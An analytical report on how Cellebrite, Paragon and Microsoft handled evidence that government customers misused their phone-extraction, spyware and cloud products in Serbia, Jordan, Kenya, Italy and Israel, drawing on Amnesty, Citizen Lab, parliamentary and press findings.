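Cellebrite's main product line is the Universal Forensic Extraction Device (UFED). An officer connects a phone to it by cable, and it copies messages, photos, passwords, location history and sometimes deleted files. If the owner won't give the passcode, UFED can try many passcodes or exploit a flaw in the phone's software to get past the lock. This is harder if nobody has unlocked the phone since it last restarted, because much of the data is still encrypted.

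UFED leaves traces on the phones it opens. An iPhone records the ID of a computer that pairs with it over USB. *From Protest to Peril*, Citizen Lab's January 2026 report on Jordan, reports finding the same computer ID on several seized iPhones and in software files that Cellebrite had digitally signed. It also reports traces on an Android phone of an app whose name appears in Cellebrite's signed files. These traces show that somebody used a Cellebrite tool, and often when, but not which customer used it. Citizen Lab found the same ID on phones from Jordan and Russia, so investigators have to work out which agency it was from who had the phone at the time.

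Cellebrite says on its website that it has no access to the data its customers extract, but that its tools keep an auditable record of what users do with that data. It could ask for those records after a complaint, as NSO does with its customers' logs, but it does not say on the website whether it does so.

Cellebrite says that since March 2021 it has been able to stop an internet-connected UFED from working once its licence expires. It is also moving customers to annual subscriptions, under which the device stops as soon as the licence runs out. But UFED has historically had an offline mode, and a device that stays offline presumably can't receive an instruction to shut down. Cellebrite can only withhold updates from a customer who keeps the device offline, which takes effect slowly.

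### Leaving China, Russia, Belarus and Bangladesh

Cellebrite's first withdrawals covered whole countries or territories. In 2020 it announced that it would stop selling in Hong Kong and mainland China, after reports that Hong Kong police had used its tools on the phones of detained protesters. About six months before it cancelled its contracts in Russia and Belarus in March 2021, Eitay Mack, an Israeli human rights lawyer, had petitioned a Tel Aviv court over the company's sales to Russia's Investigative Committee, which prosecutes many opposition figures. Later in 2021 Cellebrite said it had left Bangladesh, where it had sold to the Rapid Action Battalion, a police unit accused of torture and extrajudicial killings. Access Now had been campaigning against the company's Nasdaq listing over such sales.

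The evidence of misuse varied widely. Russian investigators reportedly used UFED on the phone of the opposition politician Lyubov Sobol. In Belarus, activists feared that the authorities might be using it against the 2020 protesters, but Citizen Lab's lists of reported abuses include no individual Belarusian case. Cellebrite seems to have judged these governments too risky as customers without needing proof against a particular agency.

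Cellebrite then formalized this kind of screening. In 2021 it set up an Ethics and Integrity Committee to advise the board, according to a company reply in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Cellebrite responds to allegations it has not addressed transactions* (2021). It also keeps an internal list of countries it won't sell to, which it updates with input from its executives, its compliance officer and the committee. On its website, the company names Bangladesh, Belarus, China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia and Venezuela as examples, and attributes those decisions partly to concerns about human rights and data security. By December 2024 the company said it had voluntarily stopped selling to customers in more than 60 countries since 2020, but it did not name them all.

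Cellebrite also had a financial reason to screen its customers. In a 2021 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, quoted by Citizen Lab, the company acknowledged that customers might use its products in ways "incompatible with human rights". It warned investors that revelations of abuse could hurt its revenue.

A country list does little, however, about a democratic customer that misuses the product. Statewatch's *From elite IDF units to European police* (2026), published in December, reports that authorities across Europe are using Cellebrite's software to target activists, journalists and migrants, often without properly applying legal safeguards.

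The withdrawals also failed to end all use of Cellebrite's tools. Chinese police reportedly went on acquiring its products, and resellers reportedly kept supplying Hong Kong with the technology and its updates. The best evidence comes from Russia, where police detained Andrey Pivovarov, the former leader of the opposition group Open Russia, on 31 May 2021 and took his iPhone 12. According to Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite*, published in June 2026, the phone contained traces of UFED from 17 June 2021, about three months after the company had cancelled its Russian contracts. An expert report by Russia's interior ministry, which Pivovarov received during his prosecution, names the Cellebrite products and shows that officials searched his data for the names of other opposition figures. He was sentenced to four years in prison and freed in a prisoner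 exchange in 2024.

In *Response Requested*, Cellebrite's chief marketing officer, David Gee (2026), replied that any use in Russia after March 2021 was "entirely unauthorized" and that old equipment becomes ineffective "within a short period of time". That may well be true after five years without updates, but investigators were able to open Pivovarov's phone, a model less than a year old at the time. Gee also wrote that Cellebrite had terminated the existing licences, but the machines evidently kept working. SC Media's *Russia reportedly hacked dissident’s phone with Cellebrite tools after company cut ties* (2026) cites Mack's argument that revoking a licence does not prevent a former customer from misusing the technology.

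Gee also asked whether Citizen Lab was biased against a company founded in Israel, since it had not investigated Magnet Forensics, a Canadian competitor. This might be a fair question about how the researchers choose their subjects, but it does not affect the finding about Pivovarov, which the Russian government's own document confirms.

### Amnesty's evidence from Serbia

In February 2024 Serbian police stopped Slaviša Milanov, a local journalist, supposedly to test him for drink-driving. He switched off his phone and left it at the police station's reception desk while officers questioned him about his work. They did not ask for his passcode or tell him they wanted to search the phone. When he got it back, its data and wi-fi were turned off, and he asked Amnesty to examine it.

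Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (16 December 2024) reports that UFED was used to unlock the phone while the police had it. Someone then installed a previously unknown spyware program, which Amnesty named NoviSpy. It can collect data from the phone and turn on the microphone and camera. Installing it required an unlocked phone, so Amnesty concluded that the infection had depended on Cellebrite's tool. Amnesty found the same sequence on at least one other activist's phone.

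Amnesty's researchers examined the phones of about two dozen activists and journalists with software that collects system logs and other records. They compared traces in those records with the times when the police or the Security Information Agency (BIA), Serbia's intelligence service, had each phone. They also linked NoviSpy to BIA. The spyware samples sent data to servers in Serbia, and one sample was configured to connect to a range of internet addresses associated with the agency. Configuration data also pointed to a BIA employee who had earlier been involved in Serbia's attempts to buy spyware from Hacking Team.

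Google provided some outside support for these findings. Its security researchers used Amnesty's evidence to identify a flaw in Qualcomm chip software that UFED had exploited on another activist's phone, and Qualcomm fixed the flaw in October 2024. Google also removed NoviSpy from affected phones, according to *Serbia*, Amnesty International's press release for the report. Amnesty did not link every NoviSpy infection to Cellebrite. It found the spyware on the phone of an activist from the group Krokodil who had visited BIA's office that October, but did not report traces of UFED.

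Norway's foreign ministry funded a donation of UFED equipment to Serbia's interior ministry, and UNOPS, a United Nations agency, handled the purchase. Amnesty criticised the Norwegian ministry and UNOPS for failing to assess the risks properly. The Norwegian ministry called the reported misuse "alarming" and said it expected UNOPS to investigate.

### The review and the cut-off

On the day Amnesty's report came out, Cellebrite (2024) said it was investigating and might end its relationship with "any relevant agencies". It also said that its products do not install malware. Amnesty had found that the authorities used UFED to open the phones and then installed their own spyware; it had not claimed that Cellebrite's products installed it.

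BIA said it worked strictly within Serbian law and could not comment on "nonsensical allegations" (Euronews, 2024). The police made no public comment. Ten Serbian civil society organisations filed a criminal complaint against the police and intelligence authorities, and the prosecutor for high-tech crime registered the case in January 2025.

At least one Serbian agency could still use UFED during Cellebrite's ten-week review. On 25 December, nine days after the report, plain-clothes men seized a 23-year-old student protester outside a meeting of the ruling party and drove him to a police station in Belgrade. He switched off his phone and handed it over. Amnesty International's *Cellebrite zero-day exploit used to target phone of Serbian student activist* (2025) reconstructs what happened next from the phone's logs, and identifies him only as "Vedran".

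At 20:24 an officer plugged in a device consistent with a Cellebrite adapter. It emulated a series of accessories, including a webcam, a sound card and a mouse. Android contains old code for running thousands of such accessories, and the adapter exploited flaws in that code to take control of the phone. The screen was unlocked by 20:37. Someone then tried to install an unknown app, but the phone required a fingerprint or PIN and appears to have blocked the installation. Vedran got the phone back after midnight.

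In 2020, the US State Department advised American sellers to suspend first and investigate afterwards. If Cellebrite had done this, it might have protected Vedran, provided it could reach the machine.

On 25 February 2025 Cellebrite announced that it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products "at this time". It gave no findings and did not say who had made the decision. Three days later Amnesty published Vedran's case and said it had evidence of at least two more cases. Amnesty's researchers had confirmed in January that Cellebrite had been used on his phone, but it is unclear whether the company knew about this when it made its decision.

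Cellebrite's announcement applied only to "relevant customers", which could mean BIA, the police, the interior ministry or some combination, so other Serbian agencies may have kept their licences. Some press reports, including The Record's *Cellebrite cuts off Serbia over abuse of phone-cracking software against civil society*, treated it as a cut-off of the whole country. The announcement's phrase "at this time" suggests a suspension, and Amnesty International took it that way, asking Cellebrite to overhaul its due diligence before reinstating anybody. In June 2026, however, Citizen Lab listed Serbia among the countries where the company had terminated contracts. It is not publicly known how long the cut-off was meant to last, whether the devices stopped working, or whether any agency has regained access.

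### The allegations in Jordan and Kenya

Citizen Lab's report on Jordan describes seven cases between late 2023 and mid-2025, mostly connected with protests in support of Palestinians in Gaza. The researchers examined four phones that the authorities had seized and returned, and found traces of Cellebrite on all of them. In one case, officers unlocked a student's iPhone by holding it to the student's face. When the student collected the phone after being released from prison, the passcode was on tape stuck to the back, though the student had never disclosed it.

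The evidence for the other three cases comes from court records in which Jordanian police describe using Cellebrite's tools. Their attempts failed in two of the cases. In the third, police wanted to know whether a young activist's phone was logged in to a particular social media account. They copied far more data than they needed to check this and found no trace of the account.

Jordan's 2023 Cybercrime Law makes it a crime to share "fake news" about national security or to provoke "sedition". One human rights defender whose phone showed traces of Cellebrite was fined 5,000 dinars (about $7,000) for posts criticising Arab governments' policies towards Israel. In a follow-up letter to Cellebrite's public relations firm, Citizen Lab (2026) noted that the UN human rights chief had condemned Jordan's cybercrime laws.

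Cellebrite did not deny the findings. Its public relations firm replied that the company did not comment on specifics "as a matter of policy" and pointed to its ethics committee.

In July 2025, Kenyan police arrested Boniface Mwangi, an activist who plans to run for president in 2027, and seized his devices. When police returned his Samsung phone in September, it no longer had password protection, although he says he never gave them the password. Citizen Lab's *Not Safe for Politics* (2026) reports that the phone had traces of the same Cellebrite app as in Jordan, dated to about 20 and 21 July, when police had the phone. Citizen Lab called on Cellebrite to suspend the Kenyan agencies concerned and investigate.

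Cellebrite did not answer Citizen Lab's questions about Kenya, but a spokesman told a reporter that the company investigates and takes "decisive action" when somebody presents "credible, substantiated evidence" directly to its team, according to CyberScoop's *Citizen Lab links Cellebrite to the hacking of a Kenyan presidential candidate’s phone*. He added that the company does not respond to speculation. The Kenyan government did not comment.

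### Why Serbia and not Jordan or Kenya?

The strength of the evidence does not explain why Cellebrite acted on Serbia but not on Jordan. The traces found in Jordan are of the same general kind as those in Serbia, and the Jordanian court records are arguably better evidence that the authorities used the tool, because they come from the police themselves. The Kenyan evidence is weaker, consisting mainly of one app name on one phone, so a cautious company might reasonably want more before cutting off a national police force. But Cellebrite could still have opened and announced an investigation, as it did within a day in the Serbian case.

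The spokesman's condition that evidence go "directly to our team" doesn't explain the difference well either. Citizen Lab sent Cellebrite a summary of its Jordanian findings in December 2025, before publishing them. Cellebrite could fairly object that a summary is not the underlying data, but it does not seem to have asked for more.

The legal setting may matter more to Cellebrite's decisions than the strength of the evidence. Cellebrite told Amnesty that it licenses its products for lawful use, with a warrant or the owner's consent. Serbian police clearly breached those terms when they gave Milanov no legal basis for searching his phone, and someone then planted spyware on it. In Jordan, several of the searches were part of prosecutions under a law in force. Kenyan police had a search warrant when they seized Mwangi's devices, though it is unclear whether it allowed them to copy his phone.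 A company that checks only whether police followed local procedure could conclude that neither Jordan nor Kenya had broken its terms.

Cellebrite has not publicly given this explanation, which would be hard to reconcile with its own rules. The company says on its website that it will act when customers use its technology in a way that is "not in accordance with international law" or that conflicts with its corporate values. Citizen Lab argues that prosecuting people for peaceful criticism violates international law even when a local court approves it. The explanation also doesn't cover every Jordanian case. In two of the four cases where Citizen Lab examined the phones, the authorities did not invoke the Cybercrime Law, though they may have had another legal basis.

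Citizen Lab's explanation is that Cellebrite is "reactive" and selective. "Reactive" seems right, since the company's known withdrawals followed outside pressure and none appears to have begun with its own checks. But Jordan and Kenya also drew public criticism, so publicity alone can't explain why only Serbia lost access.

The Serbian investigation was unusually damaging for Cellebrite because it led Google and Qualcomm to fix flaws that UFED had been exploiting, which made the product less useful to customers everywhere. Hacking Team's managers worried about a similar kind of exposure in Ethiopia. There are no leaked emails to show whether Cellebrite's managers shared this worry, and the values of the Serbian, Jordanian and Kenyan contracts are not public, so it is hard to test whether money influenced the decisions.

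Cellebrite may also have suspended a Jordanian or Kenyan agency without announcing it, since its policy is not to comment on specifics. But it had commented on Serbia, and if it keeps a suspension secret, the agency's victims can't know whether they are still at risk.

Citizen Lab has proposed that Cellebrite's tools leave a watermark on every phone they open, with a code unique to the customer. When Cellebrite received a complaint, it could then confirm which customer was responsible without seeing the extracted data. Hacking Team put hidden watermarks in its spyware more than a decade ago, so the idea is probably feasible. Citizen Lab (2026) asked about watermarks again in its February letter on Kenya, which Cellebrite did not answer.

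## Paragon's break with Italy, 2025–2026

Paragon Solutions, an Israeli spyware maker, stopped serving Italy's two intelligence agencies in 2025 after a journalist and several activists learned that someone had targeted their phones. Paragon says it left because Italy would not let it check whether the agencies had spied on the journalist. Italian officials say the two sides agreed to part.

Paragon's spyware, Graphite, reads messages on an infected phone, including those sent through encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. The company's founders include former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak and a former commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The American investment firm AE Industrial Partners reportedly bought the company shortly before the scandal. Paragon says that it sells only to democratic countries and that its terms forbid customers from targeting journalists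 or civil society.

### From WhatsApp's warning to the reported termination

On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp announced that Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 of its users. The attacker had added each person to a WhatsApp group and sent a PDF file. The phone automatically generated a preview of the file, which ran the malicious code without the owner tapping anything. WhatsApp had noticed suspicious activity in October 2024, found the flaw on 11 December and closed it on 17 December, according to the *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025). This report by COPASIR, the Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee, is the fullest official account of the case.

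The Italian authorities had two weeks' warning. On 15 January WhatsApp's lawyers told the national cybersecurity agency that the attack had affected Italian numbers, and named Paragon. Two days later the agency informed the DIS, the department that coordinates the intelligence services. On 31 January the lawyers said seven Italian phones were affected, without saying whose they were.

Some of the owners said publicly that WhatsApp had warned them. Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, did so that evening. In 2024 Fanpage had published an undercover investigation of the youth wing of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party. WhatsApp had also warned Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, two founders of Mediterranea Saving Humans, which rescues migrants at sea.

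Meloni's office denied that the intelligence services or the government were behind the attacks on the journalist and the activists. On 6 February, *Owner of spyware used in alleged WhatsApp breach ends contract with Italy* (Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida, 2025) reported that Paragon had terminated the contract. An anonymous source said the company first suspended Italy "out of an abundance of caution" when an allegation emerged, then ended the contract after determining that Italy had broken its terms of service and ethical framework. A Paragon representative would neither confirm nor deny this.

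If the source is right, Paragon went from the first allegation to termination in less than a week, whereas Cellebrite took ten weeks to suspend its Serbian customers. Paragon seems unlikely to have established much in that time. WhatsApp's warning identified the spyware maker but not the government using the spyware, and Paragon later told COPASIR that it does not know whom its customers target. Italian officials may have told Paragon something in private, but no such conversation is on record.

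### Two accounts of how the contracts ended

On 12 February the government told the Chamber of Deputies that no contract between Paragon and the intelligence services had ended. Two days later, according to COPASIR, Paragon agreed with the foreign intelligence agency, AISE, and the domestic one, AISI, to stop using Graphite on new targets because of the uproar in the press. The pause was to last until COPASIR and the cybersecurity agency had looked into the matter. COPASIR adds that a decision to end the contracts followed, but does not say who made it or why.

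On 9 June, four days after the committee's report came out, Paragon gave a different account. The company said it had offered both the government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato, and that it had terminated its contracts because the authorities declined (Amante, *What is the Paragon case and what is happening*). Intelligence sources replied that both sides had signed a document on 12 April ending their relationship "without any further demands or obligations", according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case*.

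| | Paragon's side | The Italian side |
|---|---|---|
| First pause | Paragon suspended Italy soon after the first allegation | Paragon and both agencies agreed on 14 February to stop targeting new people |
| End of the contracts | By 6 February, according to the anonymous source | 12 April, in a signed document |
| Who ended them | Paragon | Both sides, by agreement |
| Reason | In February, a breach of terms; in June, Italy's refusal of a check | None given |

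The Italian account fits the dates better. If Paragon had already terminated the contracts by 6 February, it would have had nothing left to pause on 14 February, unless it had changed its mind in between. But a signed document does not show which side wanted to end the contracts, because a supplier that has decided to leave may still want the customer to sign a release from further claims.

Paragon's two explanations are also hard to reconcile. The source said in February that the company had already determined that Italy broke the terms, but Paragon said in June that Italy had prevented it from finding out. These could both be true if the February explanation concerned the activists and the June one concerned Cancellato, though Paragon has not said so. Paragon had a commercial reason to comment publicly in June, because COPASIR had just cleared a customer that the company had reportedly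 dropped for misconduct.

The February pause applied only to new targets, so it did not protect people whose phones were already infected. Hacking Team's suspension of Ethiopia had the same limitation.

### Why Italy refused to open the logs

Each Graphite operator signs in with a username and password. The system stores the information taken from each target in a database and records every operation and every access to the system in an audit log, both on the customer's own servers. The customer can delete entries from the database but not from the audit log, so if an Italian operator had used Graphite on Cancellato's phone, the log should contain a record of it.

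Paragon could not read the log without the agencies' permission. Intelligence sources told the Italian press that Paragon's proposed audit was "invasive" and "unverifiable in its scope, results and method". They also said an inspection by a private, foreign company would expose confidential data and severely damage the agencies' reputation with other intelligence services.

The worry is understandable, because anyone searching the log for one phone number has access to the others in it. Paragon's staff might have seen who else the agencies were watching, and the agencies could not have been certain that the company had searched only for Cancellato or had copied nothing. A foreign service that shares secrets with Italy might then wonder whether Paragon had seen information about its own operations. Paragon's links to veterans of Israeli intelligence probably added to the worry.

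Still, the audit log also records any visits by Paragon's technicians for maintenance or updates, so the agencies had not completely barred the company from the system. They could perhaps have let an Italian officer run the search while a Paragon engineer checked only that it was the right search. Neither side has published the details of the offer, so it is unclear how close the offer came to this arrangement.

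On 7 May, COPASIR members visited both agencies and ran a search, entering Cancellato's number themselves. According to Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught*, the committee later said it had known of Paragon's offer and considered its own search equivalent. The search kept the agencies' secrets, but from Paragon's point of view it was no substitute, because the company took no part in it and, by the Italian account, the contracts had ended almost four weeks earlier.

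### The parliamentary committee's findings

COPASIR confirmed that the agencies had used Graphite on Casarini and Caccia. The Guardian reported that Alfredo Mantovano, the undersecretary in charge of the intelligence services, had already admitted to the committee in a classified meeting that they had used it on activists. The denial from Meloni's office was therefore wrong about the activists. Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists' phones were infiltrated with spyware* describes the government as having denied only illegal surveillance, which would be easier to defend.

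The committee, COPASIR, which includes opposition members, unanimously found the surveillance lawful. The agencies suspected the men of helping foreigners enter Italy illegally, and the required approvals were on file. The agencies needed permission from the chief prosecutor at Rome's court of appeal to intercept live communications, but only from the prime minister or Mantovano to copy messages already stored on a phone. In 2023 Italy's Constitutional Court had ruled that stored messages can count as correspondence, which the constitution protects by requiring a reasoned order from a judicial authority. COPASIR therefore recommended requiring the prosecutor's permission to copy stored messages as well.

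COPASIR writes in its report that the operation in which the agencies used Graphite on Casarini ended in May 2024, but it dates Mantovano's authorisation of the spyware to 5 September and does not explain the discrepancy. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) criticises the length of the surveillance of Casarini, who had been watched intermittently for at least five years, at first by traditional methods.

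The agencies' contracts with Paragon banned the use of Graphite against journalists and human rights activists. COPASIR accepted that the agencies had complied, because they had targeted Casarini and Caccia over possible involvement in irregular immigration, not as human rights activists. Interpreted this way, the ban protects very few people, since a government can usually describe an activist it wants to watch as a suspect, as Ethiopia did with the journalist Neamin Zeleke. But if the ban covered activists whatever the reason for targeting them, anyone who runs a charity would be beyond the reach of a lawful investigation. Paragon could have reduced the problem by defining "activist" in the contract, or by requiring independent approval before a customer targeted one.

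COPASIR found no trace of Cancellato's number in either agency's database or audit log, and no request to put him under surveillance. Paragon blocks its customers from targeting numbers in certain countries, but Italy is not one of them, so a foreign customer could have targeted him. COPASIR also doubted that anyone had hacked him, because Citizen Lab had found no traces on his phone and WhatsApp's owner, Meta, could not be absolutely certain whom the spyware had affected.

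Cancellato objected that neither the government nor the committee had invited the targets to describe their experiences. The Reuters Institute notes that Italy forbids even its security services to use spyware on journalists listed as professionals in the national register, so an Italian agency would have had no defence in local law if it had spied on him.

COPASIR was also concerned that WhatsApp's warnings could reveal a lawful operation to its target. It urged parliament and the government to consider rules under which an official body would check whether surveillance was lawful before a company warned its users. Such a body might well have blocked the warnings to Casarini and Caccia, since COPASIR considers the surveillance of both men lawful. Paragon, which says it cannot see its customers' targets, might then never have heard of a possible breach.

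### Citizen Lab's forensic evidence

A week after COPASIR published its report, Citizen Lab identified two more journalists as targets of Graphite. They were Ciro Pellegrino, who runs Fanpage's newsroom in Naples, and a "prominent European journalist" who asked to remain anonymous. Apple had warned both on 29 April that they had been targeted with advanced spyware.

In January and early February 2025, the anonymous journalist's iPhone made repeated requests to a server with characteristics that Citizen Lab had earlier linked to Graphite. The phone's logs also contained an iMessage account, labeled ATTACKER1, that Citizen Lab concluded had delivered the spyware. The same account appeared in the logs of Pellegrino's phone. Each customer of a spyware company normally has its own servers and accounts, so Citizen Lab concluded that a single Paragon customer had targeted both journalists.

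Citizen Lab could not identify the customer. In Serbia, Amnesty could compare the traces on a phone with the hours when the police had held it, but an attacker using Graphite does not need physical access to the phone. The server was still online and matching Graphite's characteristics on 12 April, the day the Italian agencies say they signed the termination. The shared date may be a coincidence, since 12 April is only the latest date for which Citizen Lab reports a match.

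Citizen Lab also found traces of Graphite on Casarini's phone from seven dates between 22 December 2024 and 31 January 2025, the day WhatsApp warned him, and on Caccia's phone from 23 December. It found none on Cancellato's Android phone, but Android keeps patchy logs and may have overwritten the relevant ones, so the lack of traces was weak evidence that the phone had not been infected.

These findings gave Paragon another way to investigate. If the company keeps a record of which servers belong to which customer, it could identify the customer behind the attacks without seeing any target's name or asking Italy for its logs. Citizen Lab sent Paragon a summary on 10 June 2025 and offered to publish its reply in full, but had received no reply when the report came out. A spokesperson referred The Record to Paragon's earlier statement that it had ended its contract with Italy.

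### What the prosecutors established in 2026

Prosecutors in Rome and Naples were conducting a joint investigation, coordinated by the national anti-mafia and anti-terrorism prosecutor's office, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of 'ethical spyware'*. The postal police and a panel of university computer forensics experts examined the phones of seven people, including Cancellato and Pellegrino, according to Cronache della Campania's *Paragon case* (2026).

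In March 2026 the prosecutors said that Cancellato, Casarini and Caccia had been hacked at the same time in late 2024, which suggested a single "infection campaign" (Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida, 2026, *Italian activists and journalist targeted by spyware in 2024, prosecutors confirm*). *Forensic Report Finds Three Phones Hit in Single Night*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, times the intrusions at 01:17, 02:20 and 03:43 on 14 December. WhatsApp had found the flaw three days earlier and closed it three days later.

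The prosecutors' experts confirmed that Cancellato had been hacked, which COPASIR had doubted. In Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026), John Scott-Railton said the finding "makes it impossible to dismiss" the case. He asked why earlier official investigations had not reached the same conclusion.

It is still not known who hacked Cancellato. Investigators gained access to AISI's Graphite servers and found no link to him in the logs, according to Particle.news. COPASIR had found nothing in AISE's logs either. An Italian agency has admitted using Graphite on the other two men, so it would be quite a coincidence if an unrelated foreign customer had attacked Cancellato on the same night. But if an Italian agency did it, somebody must have avoided or altered a log that customers supposedly cannot delete. So Paragon either had another customer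 spying on an Italian journalist or sold a system with an unreliable log.

The experts found traces only on those three phones, not on Pellegrino's. This does not necessarily contradict Citizen Lab, which reported that someone had targeted Pellegrino but did not confirm that the infection had succeeded.

The prosecutors also sent Paragon formal requests for information through Israel, but the company had not answered them by June 2026, according to Violante (2026), in *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana*. Such requests pass between governments, so the delay may not be entirely Paragon's doing. Even so, the company had offered in 2025 to help find out what happened to Cancellato, and the prosecutors were asking for much the same help.

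In August 2026, COPASIR repeated in its *Relazione sull'attività svolta dal 1° gennaio al 31 dicembre 2025* (2026) that it had found no violations. It said it would consider the results of the criminal cases if they fell within its remit. It had also looked into reports of similar attacks on other journalists and well-known figures in Italian business and finance. Mantovano's office assured the committee that the services had acted lawfully.

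*Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that nobody in Italy had been convicted by November and that the activists still dispute the justification for spying on them. In Greece, a court convicted four executives linked to another spyware company, Intellexa, in February 2026. Their sentences are suspended while they appeal.

### Refusal as a ground for termination

A supplier that cannot see its customers' targets has to decide what to do when a customer refuses to show its logs. The refusal is weak evidence of misuse, because an agency that never shows its files to contractors would refuse whether or not it had spied on a journalist.

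A better argument for terminating anyway is that Paragon tells the public its customers may not target journalists, and it cannot honestly keep saying so about a customer whose conduct it cannot check. If customers could refuse to open the log without consequence, any of them could evade the ban. Paragon would then be ending the contract because it could not verify compliance, without claiming to have proved a breach.

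Investigating a complaint is much easier if the contract provides for it. NSO's contracts require customers to cooperate with an investigation, including by giving access to the logs. The terms of the Italian contracts that COPASIR describes include no such duty, and the committee concluded that the agencies had kept to their licences. Paragon may therefore have had no contractual right to the cooperation it asked for. A clause agreed at the time of sale could have named an auditor with a security clearance, limited the search to the phone number in the complaint and set a deadline for allowing it. Some intelligence services would refuse to sign and would buy from a less demanding supplier, but Paragon would at least find this out before delivering the spyware.

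An audit of one customer can also miss the culprit. If a foreign government attacked Cancellato, Paragon's break with Italy did nothing to stop that government, which may still have Graphite. To check, Paragon would have had to ask every customer able to target Italian numbers whether it had targeted him. Paragon has not said publicly whether it did this.

### The contract with US immigration authorities

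In 2024 Paragon agreed to a $2 million contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Biden administration reportedly suspended it while checking whether it complied with an executive order restricting the federal government's use of spyware. In this case the customer paused the contract, reportedly because of the order and not because of alleged misuse. When Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida asked about the contract in February 2025, neither ICE nor Paragon answered.

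Most of what is publicly known about Graphite's safeguards comes from Italy. Witnesses told COPASIR that the Italian licence did not allow the agencies to turn on a phone's microphone or camera, or to copy its photo gallery. The contracts also banned harming people merely because of characteristics such as religion, ethnic group or political opinion. It is unclear whether ICE's contract contains the same limits. If it does, and ICE keeps the logs on its own servers, Paragon would again need the customer's permission to investigate a complaint.

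The ban on targeting activists would be especially hard to apply to an immigration agency. COPASIR decided that the ban did not cover Casarini and Caccia because the Italian services were interested in their work with migrants, and ICE could make the same argument about many of the people most likely to complain.

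## Microsoft and the Israeli Ministry of Defense, 2025–2026

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit that was reportedly using them to keep recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls. Four months earlier, the company had reviewed its work for Israel's defence ministry and found no breach of its terms. It changed its position after checking a press investigation against its own business records, without opening any of the ministry's files.

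### The stored phone calls

The unit, known as Unit 8200, used to store on its own servers the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, wanted to store the whole population's calls, but the army's servers did not have room. The main account of what he did next is +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with the *Guardian* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call that came out on 6 August 2025. The reporters spoke to 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the *Guardian* obtained internal Microsoft documents.

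In late 2021 Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who called the partnership "critical", according to the documents. Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate area within Azure, the company's cloud platform, that officers could use from their bases. Israeli sources said the aim was to store "a million calls an hour". In 2023 Microsoft estimated internally that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

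Three Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the archive had also saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said the army would use the archive to "find the excuse" when it wanted to arrest someone but didn't have a good enough reason.

The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft was storing 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. But dozens of Israeli army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, and the documents do not show how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200.

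A Microsoft spokesperson said that the company had not known of any use of its services to surveil civilians, and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The spokesperson also said that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. After the article came out, the Israeli army denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it "on the storage or processing of data".

### The first review

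Microsoft published the results of its first review in May 2025, after employees and the press raised concerns about the war in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) said it had investigated internally and hired an outside firm for additional fact-finding. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents, and found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI products to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service or AI code of conduct. Fortune pointed out that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or release its report.

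Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or the ministry's government cloud operations, which ran on other companies' systems. The review covered neither. These limits do not explain why the review missed the phone calls, which were reportedly stored in Microsoft's own data centres.

One possible explanation is that the reviewers were looking for something other than mass surveillance. Microsoft's May statement cited its ban on uses that inflict harm on people and did not mention mass surveillance. An employee who knew that Unit 8200 was storing a huge amount of audio might still have said truthfully that he knew of no case in which Azure had helped to kill anyone.

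The review also depended on what employees were willing to disclose. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that senior people at Microsoft later worried that some staff at its Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open about what they knew. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. According to people familiar with the second review, some staff in Tel Aviv had felt torn between their obligations to Microsoft and their support for the army after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

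### How Microsoft reached a finding without opening the files

On 15 August, nine days after the investigation came out, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consulting firm. The company said the *Guardian* had raised "additional and precise allegations", and that Microsoft's standard terms prohibited storing phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. The reviewers had to find out whether this had happened.

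Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had used the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He said that Microsoft does not open customers' content in this type of investigation, out of respect for their privacy.

Business records can confirm some parts of the *Guardian*'s allegation much more easily than others. Microsoft could see from its accounts that the ministry was using a lot of storage in the Netherlands and paying for certain AI services. But a storage bill doesn't show whether the data is intercepted phone calls or drone video.

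The reviewers could learn what the data was only if someone had described it, perhaps in emails between Microsoft's engineers and the unit. An intelligence source told the reporters that executives at the Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. If anyone at Microsoft put this in writing, Covington could have found it without listening to the calls. Microsoft has not disclosed whether Covington found such a message.

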